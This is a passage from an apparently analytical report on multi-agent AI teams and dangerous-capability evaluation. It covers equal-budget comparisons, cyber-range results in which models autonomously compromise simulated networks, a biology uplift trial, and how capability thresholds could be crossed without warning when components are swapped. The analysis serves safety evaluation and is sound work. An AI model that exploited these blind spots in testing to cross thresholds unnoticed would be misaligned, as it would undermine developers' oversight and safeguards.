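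Most of the teams were copies of one model, so their results are a weak test of the coverage model. An appendix describes 13 mixed teams on BrowseComp-Plus. All seven centralised mixed teams did worse than a centralised team of only the stronger model, by an average of 12.6 percentage points. The six decentralised mixed teams did 2 points better on average, too small a difference to distinguish from chance with 100 tasks.

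Centralised mixtures did better when the stronger model did the searching than when it directed the work:

| Models | Stronger model as orchestrator | Stronger model as sub-agents |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 and GPT-5 nano | 19% | 21% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 3.7 | 37% | 42% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro and 2.0 Flash | 18% | 23% |

The weakest-link model would predict this if searching were the limiting part, although each difference is small. The paper gives conflicting baselines for the 42% team. In one place, that team beats an all-Sonnet 4.5 team, which scores 32%, and in another it scores one point below the all-Sonnet team.

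Twelve of the 13 mixtures combined a stronger and a weaker model from the same company, and the weaker model may have had few skills that the stronger one lacked. The other mixture, in which Gemini 2.5 Pro directed GPT-5, scored only 17%. The study therefore provides little evidence about teams whose members have different tools, data or expertise. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a survey of agent research, argues that such teams are the easiest to justify.

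### Extra computation or teamwork?

A team of agents may beat a single agent simply because it makes more calls to the model. To measure the value of teamwork itself, researchers have to let the single agent make a similar number of calls, for instance by having it answer several times and taking a vote among the answers.

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi reanalysed nine studies to make this comparison. In one of them, by Choi and colleagues, a single attempt was right 67.0% of the time and a debate among five agents was right 71.5% of the time, an apparent gain of 4.5 points. But a majority vote on the five agents' first answers, given before they read each other's, was right 74.7% of the time, so the extra samples added about 8 points and the debate then removed about 3.

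In the studies that allowed both comparisons, 123 team results beat a single attempt, but 53 of those did not beat repeated samples from one model. Teams scored 4.2 points lower on average than repeated samples or a single agent with a matched budget. Six of the nine studies were designed as sceptical audits, so this average doesn't show how often teams help in general.

*Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Tran and Kiela, 2026) compared one agent with five kinds of team on questions that required several facts in succession. Each system had the same budget of thinking tokens, the text that a model generates while reasoning. The single agent was the best system or statistically tied with the best at every budget except the smallest, where models barely reasoned. With 500 thinking tokens, it averaged 39.0% across models and datasets, while the best team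 design averaged 38.0%.

Gemini 2.5 Pro was a partial exception. On one dataset, two teams of Gemini agents each scored 66.0% with a budget of 500 tokens, while the single agent scored 60.0%. Tran and Kiela found that a single call to Gemini tended to stop thinking well before it reached its budget, while a team's several calls produced more thinking in total, even though the budgets were equal.

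Their theoretical argument is that an agent writes its messages from information it already has. A message can leave something out, but it can't add anything about the right answer. If $Y$ is the answer, $C$ the full context and $M$ the messages produced from it, then

$$I(Y;C) \ge I(Y;M),$$

where $I$ measures how much one thing reveals about another. An agent that made perfect use of its context could therefore never do worse than a team that relied on such messages. The argument leaves room for teams when an agent uses a long context badly, or when members start with different information.

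Even then, the members have to share what they know. In an experiment with Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, Sajjadi Mohammadabadi split the evidence for each problem among five agents. A single agent with all the evidence was right 92.5% of the time. Five agents with partial evidence were right 18.2% of the time after a debate and 7.7% after a vote without discussion, compared with 25% for random guessing. All five agents disclosed everything they knew in only 6% of problems. Debate with irrelevant messages from other problems scored higher, at 24.8%, so the advantage of debate over voting may not have come from sharing evidence.

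Equal-budget comparisons have also found little benefit on tasks where agents take actions. *At Equal Inference Cost, Multi-Agent Structure Does Not Beat a Single Frozen Agent* (2026) compared one agent with a team of a planner, an executor and a critic on ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks. After an evolutionary search had improved both systems, the team scored only 1.5 points higher with the same number of model calls, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.80). When the team had two to three times as much computation as the single agent, both scored 73.9%.

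Builders can also use extra computation to let one agent think for longer. *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (2026) treats this as a choice between making one agent stronger and running many in parallel. Which is better depends on how quickly one agent improves and how often several fail together. In an example from *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (Anchan and Sen, 2026), one agent errs 16% of the time, and unlimited thinking would reduce that to 8%. If about a fifth of its errors are common to all samples, voting across samples could reduce the error rate to about 3%. If four-fifths are common, voting could reduce it only to about 13%, so thinking for longer would be better.

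### When a fresh agent is worth a hand-over

Dividing a task among agents can itself help if a long history makes a single agent less reliable. Anchan and Sen tested this by having a small open model, gpt-oss-20b, keep a running balance through 20, 50 or 100 transactions, some of which reversed earlier ones. The single agent kept its whole history. In the divided system, a new agent took over every five transactions with a short note from its predecessor.

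The single agent failed on 2.7% of steps when its context held fewer than 2,000 tokens and on 71% when it held more than 36,000. Anchan and Sen also measured the loss at each hand-over in separate runs. They used only these measurements to predict how often each system would handle a whole ledger correctly, leaving out one type of transaction whose errors depended on earlier mistakes.

| Transactions | Single agent, predicted | Single agent, observed | Fresh agents, predicted | Fresh agents, observed |
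|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 46% | 50% | 61% | 69% |
| 50 | 1% | 6% | 27% | 24% |
| 100 | 0% | 0% | 7% | 11% |

When the chain model allowed per-step success to fall as the context grew, it predicted the winner each time. These runs also provide direct evidence on hand-overs, which METR's fitted hazard curves could not give. The estimated loss per hand-over was about 3.5%, but the confidence interval was wide and included zero.

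A simplified case shows where the balance tips. Suppose a step fails with probability $\varepsilon$, and define its loss as $-\ln(1-\varepsilon)$, so that multiplying success rates becomes adding losses. Each token in the context adds $\lambda$ to the loss, each step adds $k$ tokens, each note has $s$ tokens and each hand-over adds a loss of $h$. If a fresh agent does every step, it avoids a loss of $\lambda(k(t-1)-s)$ at step $t$. Adding this up from step 2 to step $L$ and subtracting the cost of the hand-overs gives an advantage of

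$$(L-1)\left(\frac{\lambda k L}{2} - \lambda s - h\right),$$

which is positive when

$$L > \frac{2(h+\lambda s)}{\lambda k}.$$

In Anchan and Sen's illustration, each step adds 400 tokens, each note has 300 tokens, $\lambda$ is 0.000005 and $h$ is 0.02. With these values, fresh agents do better on tasks of 22 steps or more. If a longer context does no harm, $\lambda$ is zero and hand-overs only add losses. MAKER could use a hand-over at every one of its million moves because each agent received the complete position of the disks, so almost no information could be lost.

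Extra computation doesn't easily explain the ledger result. The divided system generated about twice as many tokens as the single agent on ledgers of 20 transactions. On ledgers of 100, where only the divided system succeeded, the two generated almost the same number. The single agent also read ten times as much text as the divided system on the longest ledgers, because it reread its history at every step.

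The benefit came from a shorter context, which doesn't require a second agent. A single agent could shorten its context by regularly replacing its history with a summary, though it too would lose information each time. The ledger experiment didn't include such an agent, and it tested only one model on one kind of task.

Anchan and Sen describe an audit by Jwalapuram and colleagues that found a larger gain. The task hid investors' transactions in long tables of prices. An expert-designed team, with separate agents extracting and calculating each investor's figures, raised GPT-5's score from 57.0 to 96.5 and cost only 16% more than repeated sampling. Six automatically designed team systems gained at most 6.6 points at two to five times the cost. The expert design raised the older GPT-4o's score only from 22.1 to 22.6, since an agent that often fails even with a short context gains little from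 starting with a new one.

### Teams of 8, 16 and 32

Coordination gets harder as a team grows because the number of possible pairs of agents grows faster than the number of agents. In November 2026, Wu, Liang and Hu varied the number of agents from 1 to 32 on eight web-development tasks in *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems*. The title refers to Fred Brooks's book on why adding programmers can slow a project down.

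Token use per agent fell until teams reached about eight agents, then rose. Wu and colleagues call that team size the optimum, but total token use rose with every increase in team size. A simple example with invented numbers produces both patterns. Suppose building an application takes 64 units of work however many agents share it, and coordinating $n$ agents takes another $n^2$ units. Use per agent is then $64/n + n$, which is lowest at eight agents, while total use rises from 65 units with one agent to 128 with eight and 1,088 with 32.

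The team with the lowest use per agent therefore doesn't necessarily have the lowest total use. The study also did not measure how the quality of the applications changed with team size. A separate comparison measured quality on five applications. A team with a coordinator and specialist roles completed 85.7% of the required functions, compared with 82.0% for Claude Code, a coding agent. The two used similar numbers of tokens, but the team took about a third longer. With only five applications, the difference in quality could easily be due to chance.

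Laboratories have used large teams of agents to finish large projects. In February 2026, Carlini described in *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* how 16 agents running Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a compiler, a program that turns source code into instructions for a computer. The work took nearly 2,000 sessions and cost about $20,000. The resulting compiler had 100,000 lines of code and could build the Linux operating system for three types of processor.

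The compiler project suited parallel work because it had many separate features and automatic tests. Carlini designed the tests and the environment that let the agents work without supervision. Earlier Opus 4 models could barely produce a working compiler, so the result depended on a better model as well as on the size of the team. No single agent was given the same 2,000 sessions for comparison, so it is unclear whether the team achieved more than one agent could have or only finished sooner. According to Tran and Kiela, Anthropic attributed much of the advantage of an earlier multi-agent research system to extra computation.

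Coding agents can do badly when they share work more closely. Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* reports that the best agents in one study lost nearly half their capability when working in pairs. The senior researcher, Diyi Yang, attributed this to poor social skills rather than poor coding. This result is compatible with Carlini's compiler if tests and a clear division of the code can replace much of the communication that agents handle badly.

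A reliable checker also lets a team make good use of more computation. *WybeCoder* (2026) tested a system that divides the job of writing mathematically verified code into smaller goals. Giving more computation to one copy of the system worked better than starting a second copy until the budget reached about 1,200 model calls. For agents that worked through the problem in sequence, this was true only up to about 22 calls.

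### Matching task structures to models

Which model fits depends on how the work divides, what each agent can see and whether the system can check the results. The table assumes that the single agent can use about as much computation as the several agents combined. The financial analysis row is the least certain because the two sides of that comparison may not have used equal computation.

| Task structure | Example | Effect of adding agents | Model that fits best |
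|---|---|---|---|
| One question, with the same information for every agent and no reliable checker | Questions that need several facts | Little or no gain over repeated samples from a good model | Strongest member |
| Many possible solutions and a reliable checker | Verified code | Gain from attempts that fail in different ways | Coverage |
| Agents with different tools, data or permissions | Research using private databases | Gain if the agents share what they find | Coverage |
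| Separate parts, all needed for the final result | Financial analysis | Gain if the extra agents improve the poorest part | Weakest link |
| A short sequence that one agent can easily follow | Crafting in PlanCraft | Loss from needless division and hand-overs | Chain |
| A long sequence that overloads one agent's context | Reconciling a ledger | Gain if fresh contexts save more than hand-overs lose | Chain, with per-step success falling as context grows |

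## Do tests of the parts predict the whole?

A developer can test for a dangerous capability with component tests, which each measure one part of a task, such as finding a flaw in a program, or with end-to-end tests, which run the whole task. Component tests cost less to run and show where a system is weak. They may also be the only acceptable option, because nobody can let a system attempt a real disaster to see whether it would succeed.

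The four models differ on how to predict the result for the whole task from component scores. Under the strongest-member model, component scores don't help, because the developer needs an end-to-end score for each agent. Under the coverage model, the developer checks that at least one member passes each component test. Under the weakest-link model, the developer takes the lowest score, and under the chain model, the developer multiplies the scores.

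Even without choosing a model, basic probability sets limits. If part $j$ succeeds in a share $q_j$ of runs, the share $P$ of runs in which all $m$ parts succeed must satisfy

$$\max\left(0,\; \sum_{j} q_j - (m-1)\right) \;\le\; P \;\le\; \min_j q_j.$$

The weakest-link model gives the upper limit on the whole system's success rate. The lower limit applies when no two parts fail in the same run. For three parts with success rates of 90%, 80% and 70%, the limits are 40% and 70%, and the chain model gives 50%. For 32 parts at 97% each, the limits are 4% and 97%, and the chain model gives 38%. A developer can therefore predict little about a long task from component scores unless they also know how failures overlap. The limits assume that the tests cover every part and that each part is as hard in the task as it was in its test.

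### Novices with models in a laboratory

A large biology trial recorded success on both single tasks and a whole workflow. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to two groups for eight weeks in the summer of 2025. One group could use the internet, and the other could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous questions. Everyone worked alone, with harmless materials, on five tasks that together stand in for the work of producing a virus.

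The system in this trial was a person using a model rather than a team of AI agents. The models gave advice, while the person had to ask the right questions, judge the answers and do the work by hand.

| Share of people who succeeded | Internet only | Internet and models |
|---|---|---|
| Pipetting | 78% | 82% |
| Cell culture | 55% | 69% |
| Molecular cloning | 18% | 16% |
| Virus production | 12% | 18% |
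| RNA measurement | 7% | 10% |
| Core workflow (the three middle tasks) | 6.6% | 5.2% |

People with models did better on four of the five tasks, but four of them completed the core workflow, compared with five people in the other group. The ratio of the two completion rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the models could have cut completion by three-quarters or more than doubled it. The difference on cell culture was close to statistical significance (p = 0.059). In a later analysis that pooled all five tasks, models raised success on a typical task by an estimated factor of about 1.4, but the 95% interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62.

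The single-task rates allow a check on the chain model. People could attempt virus production only after succeeding at cell culture, so the success rate for virus production already reflects success at both. If success at cloning were unrelated to success at virus production, as the chain model assumes, about four of the 153 people would have completed the core workflow. The weakest-link model assumes that everyone who passed the hardest task also passed the other two, which would give 21 people. Nine people completed it, which is between the two predictions.

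The likely reason is that the same people tended to succeed at several tasks. Some were probably more able or more persistent, and Hong and colleagues counted the 25 people who dropped out or missed too many sessions as failing to complete the workflow. A chain calculation based on group averages misses such differences between people, just as an average success rate hides the difference between easy and hard tasks.

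Hong and colleagues had allowed for this overlap when they planned the trial. They expected people without models to succeed at the three core tasks 53%, 58.5% and 42% of the time. Multiplying these rates gives a 13% chance of succeeding at all three, but assuming a moderate correlation between cell culture and virus production raised their forecast to 18.8%. For people with models, they forecast 40.4%. Both forecasts were far too high, mainly because the researchers had overestimated success on the individual tasks. For example, they expected 85.5% of people with models to succeed at cloning, but only 16% did.

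The low completion rates also reduced the trial's statistical power. It had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completing the workflow.

Models helped people make partial progress more consistently than they helped people finish. The group with models did better at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that Hong and colleagues tracked. The exception was the final step of cloning, a task on which the models often gave wrong answers. People with models first requested cloning materials sooner, but they requested the right ones at about the same rate as people without models.

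AI models had already beaten experts on written biology tests. Under the coverage model, giving a person access to that knowledge should have supplied what they lacked, but the person and the AI model also had to work together. Hong and colleagues suggest that novices may not recognise a wrong answer or know what to ask next. People who used the models more did not do significantly better at cell culture, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. The models in the trial are now more than a year old, and newer models or more practised users might do better.

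Even the core workflow tested its three tasks separately. To complete it, participants had to pass each task at some point during the eight weeks, with as many attempts as they liked. A real project would also require them to join the tasks into one continuous process, obtain materials and set up a laboratory, so the completion rates of 5% to 7% probably overstate how often these novices could have finished one.

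### Thirty-two steps through a network

Cybersecurity tests come closer to measuring the whole task. The AI Security Institute, a British government body, tests models on "cyber ranges", simulated networks that an agent has to take over without human help. The first, The Last Ones, has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. The institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, published in April 2026, reports that the model succeeded 73% of the time on narrow, expert-level component tests and was the first to finish The Last Ones.

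In May, the AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported results for a newer version and the first completions of a second range, Cooling Tower. In December, the institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) gave results for its hardest range so far. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra finished 11 runs before an unrelated fault stopped the twelfth.

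| Reported in 2026 | Model | Range | Average steps | Full completions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April | Claude Opus 4.6 | The Last Ones | 16 of 32 | 0 of 10 |
| April | Claude Mythos Preview | The Last Ones | 22 of 32 | 3 of 10 |
| May | GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | – | 3 of 10 |
| May | Mythos Preview, newer version | The Last Ones | – | 6 of 10 |
| May | Mythos Preview, newer version | Cooling Tower | – | 3 of 10 |
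| December | GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | – | none |
| December | GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | – | 11 of 11 |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | – | 12 of 12 |

Progress before 2026 was much slower. With 10 million tokens, a tenth of the budget in the April tests, the average on The Last Ones rose from 1.7 steps for GPT-4o in August 2024 to 9.8 for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026.

### Average steps and full completions

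It would be a mistake to read 22 steps out of 32 as a per-step success rate of 69%. At that rate, fewer than one run in 100,000 would finish. A run that stops early never attempts the later steps, so the average has to allow for stopping. If every step has the same success rate $p$ and a run ends at its first failure, the average number of steps completed is

$$\sum_{j=1}^{32} p^j = \frac{p\,(1-p^{32})}{1-p},$$

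and the chance of finishing is $p^{32}$. The average number of steps therefore determines $p$, which in turn predicts the number of full completions.

| Model | Average steps | Implied per-step success | Predicted completions in 10 runs | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 16 | 95.3% | 2.2 | 0 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 22 | 97.6% | 4.6 | 3 |

Both models finished less often than predicted, though with ten runs per model, differences of this size could be due to chance. Mythos Preview's three full runs account for 96 of its roughly 220 steps, so the other seven averaged about 18 steps, compared with the 13 or 14 expected if the chance of success were the same at every step. This suggests that more runs than expected passed the early steps and then stopped at harder ones, which may explain why fewer finished.

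Runs also stopped when they reached their limit of 100 million tokens. Mythos Preview was still making progress as it approached that limit, so some unfinished runs might have succeeded with a larger budget. The per-step rate in the table therefore depends on the budget for retries and would rise with a larger one.

A per-step success rate from one range doesn't carry over to another. The newer version of Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones six times in ten, which implies a per-step rate of 98.4%. Cooling Tower, a simulated attack on an industrial control system, has only seven steps, but they were harder. The model finished it three times in ten, which implies a per-step rate of 84%.

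A failed end-to-end test can also be hard to interpret. In April, the earlier version of Mythos Preview failed to finish Cooling Tower, but it got stuck in the ordinary computer network, so the result didn't show how well it could attack industrial equipment. A component test that started at the industrial equipment would have measured that skill directly.

### The same parts score, a different whole

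If component scores predicted the whole, two models with equal component scores should get about equally far on a range. The AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, tests this. GLM-5.2, a downloadable model, matched Claude Opus 4.6 on 70 narrow tasks at all four difficulty levels. On the range The Last Ones, it kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11, then stalled and ended about level with the older Opus 4.5. DeepSeek V4-Pro, also downloadable, matched Opus 4.5 on the narrow tasks but did worse on the range than the weaker Claude Sonnet 4.5.

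In both cases, component scores overstated how far the model would get compared with its equals. The evidence comes from a small number of ranges, and the AI Security Institute treats it as weaker than the evidence from narrow tasks. We also can't tell from the step counts whether a model stalled because it lacked a skill one step required or because it couldn't keep a long plan going. The first cause would fit the weakest-link model, and the second a chain in which per-step success falls over time.

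Component tests can also become too easy to be informative. By May 2026, Mythos Preview succeeded in every run of the institute's six longest narrow tasks, each of which would take an expert at least eight hours. GPT-5.5 succeeded in every run of five of them, yet it finished The Last Ones in only three of ten runs. If a model passes all of 30 independent component tests, its true success rate could still be as low as about 90% (at 95% confidence), and a chain of 32 such parts would then succeed only 4% of the time. The true rate could also be so close to 100% that the chain would almost always succeed.

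Component scores can also understate what the whole system can do. If each of the 32 steps in The Last Ones were as hard as an expert-level component test, a model with a 73% success rate on those tests would finish about once in 24,000 attempts, whereas Mythos Preview finished three times in ten. Most steps must have been easier, or the model must have been able to retry them. A chain with four expert-level steps and 28 near-certain ones would succeed 28% of the time, close to the actual figure. To predict the whole, a tester needs to know how hard each step is as well as how many there are.

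Scores can also differ because they count different things. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, reports that the model solved 20 of 22 single-skill challenges (91%) at least once but averaged 59% on longer scenarios. The first figure counts a challenge as solved if any of several attempts succeeded, while the second averages over attempts. Part of the gap may therefore come from the scoring rather than the difficulty of combining skills.

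### One network and the next

Even an end-to-end test may not predict the result of another. In July, GPT-5.6 Sol got further through The Last Ones than any other model and nearly completed it on average, according to The Decoder's *open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*. But it never solved Zero Energy, which has stronger security controls and no route that the designers deliberately left open, so an agent has to find its own way in. Success on The Last Ones didn't show whether a model could do that.

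GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra could hack the test network on their own. Twelve successes in twelve runs imply, with 95% confidence, a true success rate of at least 78% on this network. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that the quickest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing. It also lists reasons why a real attack could be harder: the institute had switched off the model's safeguards, no security team was watching the network, and a mistake in the setup gave the model a head start.

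Neither the component tests nor the ranges include defenders who respond to an attack. An agent on a range can retry a failed step without anyone noticing, and the AI Security Institute points out that its ranges don't penalise actions that would set off an alarm. Defenders on a real network might stop the attack after the first failed attempt.

### Good engineering, rejected research

Developers can also test parts of AI research separately. Most such tests give an agent a fixed measure to improve, such as a small model's score after training, and check the result automatically. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested whole research projects instead. For each of two unpublished papers, they gave the central question to an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8, with six days, $3,000 of model use and extra computing power for experiments.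 The original authors, who had spent months on the same questions, then graded the agents' papers as they would grade conference submissions.

The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired faults on rented machines, ran hundreds of experiments and typeset their papers. This surprised the researchers' collaborators, since nine of the eleven who answered the question had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix. But the authors rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6.

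The failures came from poor judgement. One agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five hours. Both agents tried their most ambitious ideas on small or artificial datasets, treated the disappointing results as final and moved on to weaker claims. Neither spent even half of its budget for model use. Tests with a fixed measure largely leave out this kind of judgement, because the test's designer has already decided what counts as success.

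Feedback didn't solve the problem. Each agent could send drafts to a separate AI reviewer, which rejected every version over about fifteen rounds and raised many of the faults that the authors later found. The agents added caveats and narrowed their claims, but kept the same basic design. Retries raise the chance of success only if the agent changes whatever caused the last failure. The rejections also don't prove that the reviewer could recognise good research, since neither agent produced a good paper for it to judge.

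The evidence covers only two research questions and five runs, two of which were pilots. The authors knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approaches. But Kirgis and colleagues also gave the agents an extra day and asked them to rewrite unclear drafts, which should have helped them. Repeating one project with GPT-5.6 Sol produced nearly all the same failures. That model also failed every run of Zero Energy, which its successors solved every time, so the research result could become outdated just as quickly.

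It is also unclear how much of AI progress depends on open-ended research. If much of that progress comes from improving scores on fixed measures, component tests may be closer to the real task than these two projects were.

### Errors that cancel out

Component scores overstate the system's capability when the tests left out something the task needs, such as research judgement, or when work loses quality as it passes from one part to the next. They understate it when the system can retry a failed part, find another route or get help from another agent. These errors can occur together. The table uses an invented example in which a task has ten tested parts and the system does each correctly 80% of the time. Each row adds one feature to the calculation.

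| What the calculation includes | Chance of finishing |
|---|---|
| Ten tested parts, one attempt each | 11% |
| One independent retry of each failed part | 66% |
| Nine hand-overs, each 95% reliable | 42% |
| One untested part, done correctly 30% of the time | 13% |

A developer who multiplied the component scores would predict a success rate of 11%, and an end-to-end test would measure about 13%. The numbers are close only because the prediction left out effects that nearly cancel. Retries multiplied the chance of success by six, and two other features together divided it by five. The developer might wrongly conclude from the match that component tests were enough.

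The match would disappear if any of these features changed. If users added an agent that could do the untested part 80% of the time, the system would finish 34% of the time with the same ten component scores. Developers who rely on component tests therefore need to repeat the end-to-end test whenever the tools, the retry budget or the other agents in the system change, even if the model stays the same.

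## Which model would let a threshold be crossed without warning?

A capability threshold is useful only if the developer can tell that a system is approaching it early enough to add safeguards. How much warning tests can give depends on how the components' abilities combine. A developer who tests agents one at a time will miss a group of specialists that crosses the threshold together. Testing the whole system catches that case, but if the system is strictly limited by its weakest component, its score can stay flat for years and then jump when somebody replaces that component.

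This comparison of the models assumes that the parts improve smoothly and that the threshold is 50 on a scale of 0 to 100, or a 50% chance of finishing a task.

### Smooth gains from a maximum or a union

Under the strongest-member model, testing agents individually gives a developer all the available warning. If the best agent's score rises steadily from 30 to 50 over a year, a developer who tests it every few months will see it pass 40 about halfway through. The developer has to test every agent, because a weaker one may improve faster and overtake the best, but does not have to test them together. Adding a much stronger agent would make the system's score jump, but testing that agent before it joined would reveal this.

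Under the coverage model, the team gains one skill at a time, but tasks that need many skills come within reach late. Suppose a field has ten skills, the team has nine of them, and each task needs $r$ of the ten, chosen at random. The team can do a task only if the missing skill is not among those $r$, so the share of tasks it can do is

$$1 - \frac{r}{10}.$$

A system with nine of ten skills can do 80% of the tasks that need two skills, 50% of those that need five, and none that need all ten. When it gains the tenth skill, its score on two-skill tasks rises by only 20 points, but it can now do the ten-skill task.

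A developer using a checklist of skills would see the threshold approaching, because nine of the ten skills would already be ticked. But the checklist has to be complete, and the last skill may arrive in another company's agent, where anyone testing that agent alone will find one narrow skill and no cause for alarm.

### The jump from one new part

Suppose the five necessary parts of a system score 90, 85, 80, 75 and 20. Under the weakest-link model, the system scores 20. Replacing the last part with one that scores 85 raises the system's score by 55 points to 75, the score of the new weakest part, and takes the system past the threshold in a single change.

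More generally, let $x_1$ be the lowest score and $x_2$ the next lowest. Replacing the weakest part with one of quality $r$ changes the system's score by

$$\min(r, x_2) - x_1.$$

If the new part is at least as good as the next weakest, the jump equals the gap between the two weakest parts. Improving the new part further adds nothing, so even a perfect one would lift this system only to 75.

Tests of the whole system cannot reveal this gap, because the minimum depends only on $x_1$. The table shows the system over two years in which its four better parts improve and the weakest does not.

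| | Four better parts | Weak part | System score (minimum) | Score if a part at 85 replaced the weak one | Product of the five parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 40, 35, 30, 25 | 20 | 20 | 25 | 0.2% |
| After one year | 65, 60, 55, 50 | 20 | 20 | 50 | 2.1% |
| After two years | 90, 85, 80, 75 | 20 | 20 | 75 | 9.2% |

The system scores 20 every time, while the possible jump grows from 5 points to 55. If the weak part improved gradually, the system's score would rise with it, and the developer would see it pass 30 and 40. A jump without warning happens only if someone replaces the weak part, which in software can be as simple as connecting a new tool.

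The last column shows the system's score if the parts' scores multiply instead. The score rises more than fortyfold before anyone replaces the weak part, and the replacement then raises it from 9% to 39%. The early rise gives some warning, but a developer would need many test runs to notice a change from 0.2% to 2%.

Testing one replacement at a time may not reveal a large jump in capability. Suppose the weakest part sets the system's score, and the parts score 90, 85, 80, 22 and 20. Replacing the last part with a better one raises the system only to 22, which looks reassuring, but replacing the two weakest parts with ones that score at least 80 raises it to 80. Builders may well replace several parts at once, as firms do in Gans and Goldfarb's model when they adopt machines in bundles.

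### Halving the error rate

In the chain model, a task with $n$ steps and an error rate of $\varepsilon$ per step has a success rate of

$$P = (1-\varepsilon)^n \approx e^{-n\varepsilon}$$

when $\varepsilon$ is small. Halving the error rate gives $e^{-n\varepsilon/2}$, which is the square root of $P$. Success therefore rises in a fixed sequence:

| Halvings of the error rate | Success rate | Chance that ten runs include a success |
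|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01% | 0.1% |
| 1 | 1% | 10% |
| 2 | 10% | 65% |
| 3 | 32% | 98% |
| 4 | 56% | over 99.9% |

The number of halvings needed to go from a success rate of $P_1$ to $P_2$ is

$$\log_2 \frac{\ln(1/P_1)}{\ln(1/P_2)}.$$

Raising a task's success rate from 1% to 50% takes about 2.7 halvings of the per-step error rate, and raising it from 10% to 50% takes about 1.7, however many steps the task has. For example, a 100-step task goes from 1% to 50% when the per-step error rate falls from 4.5% to 0.69%, and a 1,000-step task does so when it falls from 0.46% to 0.069%.

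With a constant hazard, halving the error rate doubles the time horizon. Faisal reports that the time horizon is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. At that pace, a system's success rate on a given task would rise from 1% to 50% in about ten months and from 10% to 50% in about six. With the falling hazard of a Weibull curve ($k = 0.6$), the same increases would take about 16 and 10 months. But that curve averages over easy and hard tasks, so success on a particular dangerous task could rise faster.

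The developer also has to notice the early successes. At a true success rate of 10%, ten trials all fail about 35% of the time. A 95% chance of at least one success in ten trials requires a true rate of about 26%, which is only one halving, or three and a half months, away from 50%. Developers also release models at intervals, so they may never test a system partway through the rise, as with the jump from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra on the Zero Energy cyber range.

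Failed runs are more informative if testers record each step. Suppose a system has a 1% chance of finishing a 100-step task. Ten runs will probably all fail, but together they will complete about 210 steps and make about ten errors. That is enough to estimate the error rate to within about a factor of two. The estimate assumes that later steps are as hard as earlier ones. Few of these runs would reach step 60, so testers need to start some runs partway through the task to test this assumption.

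### Specialists that cross together

The three agents in the financial-report example show how little tests of single agents can reveal. Adding C raises the routed system's success rate from 22% to 66%, while no agent exceeds about 8% alone. Suppose that C starts out no better than B at calculation and improves smoothly:

| C's success at calculation | C alone | Best single agent | Routed system |
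|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 2.4% | 8.1% | 22% |
| 0.5 | 4.0% | 8.1% | 36% |
| 0.7 | 5.6% | 8.1% | 51% |
| 0.9 | 7.2% | 8.1% | 66% |

The system crosses the threshold while the best single-agent score does not change. C's score rises but stays below B's. Tests of the routed system would give plenty of warning if C improved while already connected. If C were connected only after it had finished improving, even the score on those tests would jump from 22% to 66%.

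Testing as if the strongest-member model held, when the system really routes work among specialists, can therefore be a very large mistake. It also grows with the length of the task. Suppose each of $m$ steps has its own specialist, who succeeds at that step with probability $q$ and at every other step with a lower probability $s$. The team is then

$$\frac{q^m}{q\,s^{m-1}} = \left(\frac{q}{s}\right)^{m-1}$$

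times as likely to finish as any member. With $q = 0.9$ and $s = 0.4$, a four-step task gives 66% for the team and 6% for each member. A ten-step task gives 35% and 0.02%.

Poor hand-overs are unlikely to close a gap of this size. The routed system of A, B and C hands work over three times, and each hand-over would have to fail about half the time to bring the system down to B's level. Poor routing could close the gap, since choosing agents at random gives only about 10%. Real routers also capture little of the possible gain in pools of similar general-purpose models, so testing only the best model underestimates the system by less there. The danger of crossing a threshold without warning is greatest when the agents differ in obvious ways, such as in their tools or access to data.

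Better routing can also carry a system across the threshold. With the same three agents, the system finishes 29% of the time if the router picks the best agent half the time and chooses at random otherwise, and 66% of the time if it always picks the best agent. *Role differentiation as ignition of a collective information engine* (2026) reaches the same conclusion in a theoretical model of agent populations with a sharp transition to coordinated work. In that model, an operator can trigger the transition by improving only the routing, the protocols or the clarity of messages, and tests of individual agents won't detect it. Those tests still have some value, because agents below a minimum capacity can't make the transition however good the orchestration is.

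So the strongest-member assumption is the worst one for a developer who never tests agents together. But testing them together doesn't remove the danger, because replacing a component can cause an equally large jump in capability, and under a strict minimum, whole-system tests don't reveal that jump in advance either.

### Are the jumps only in the metric?

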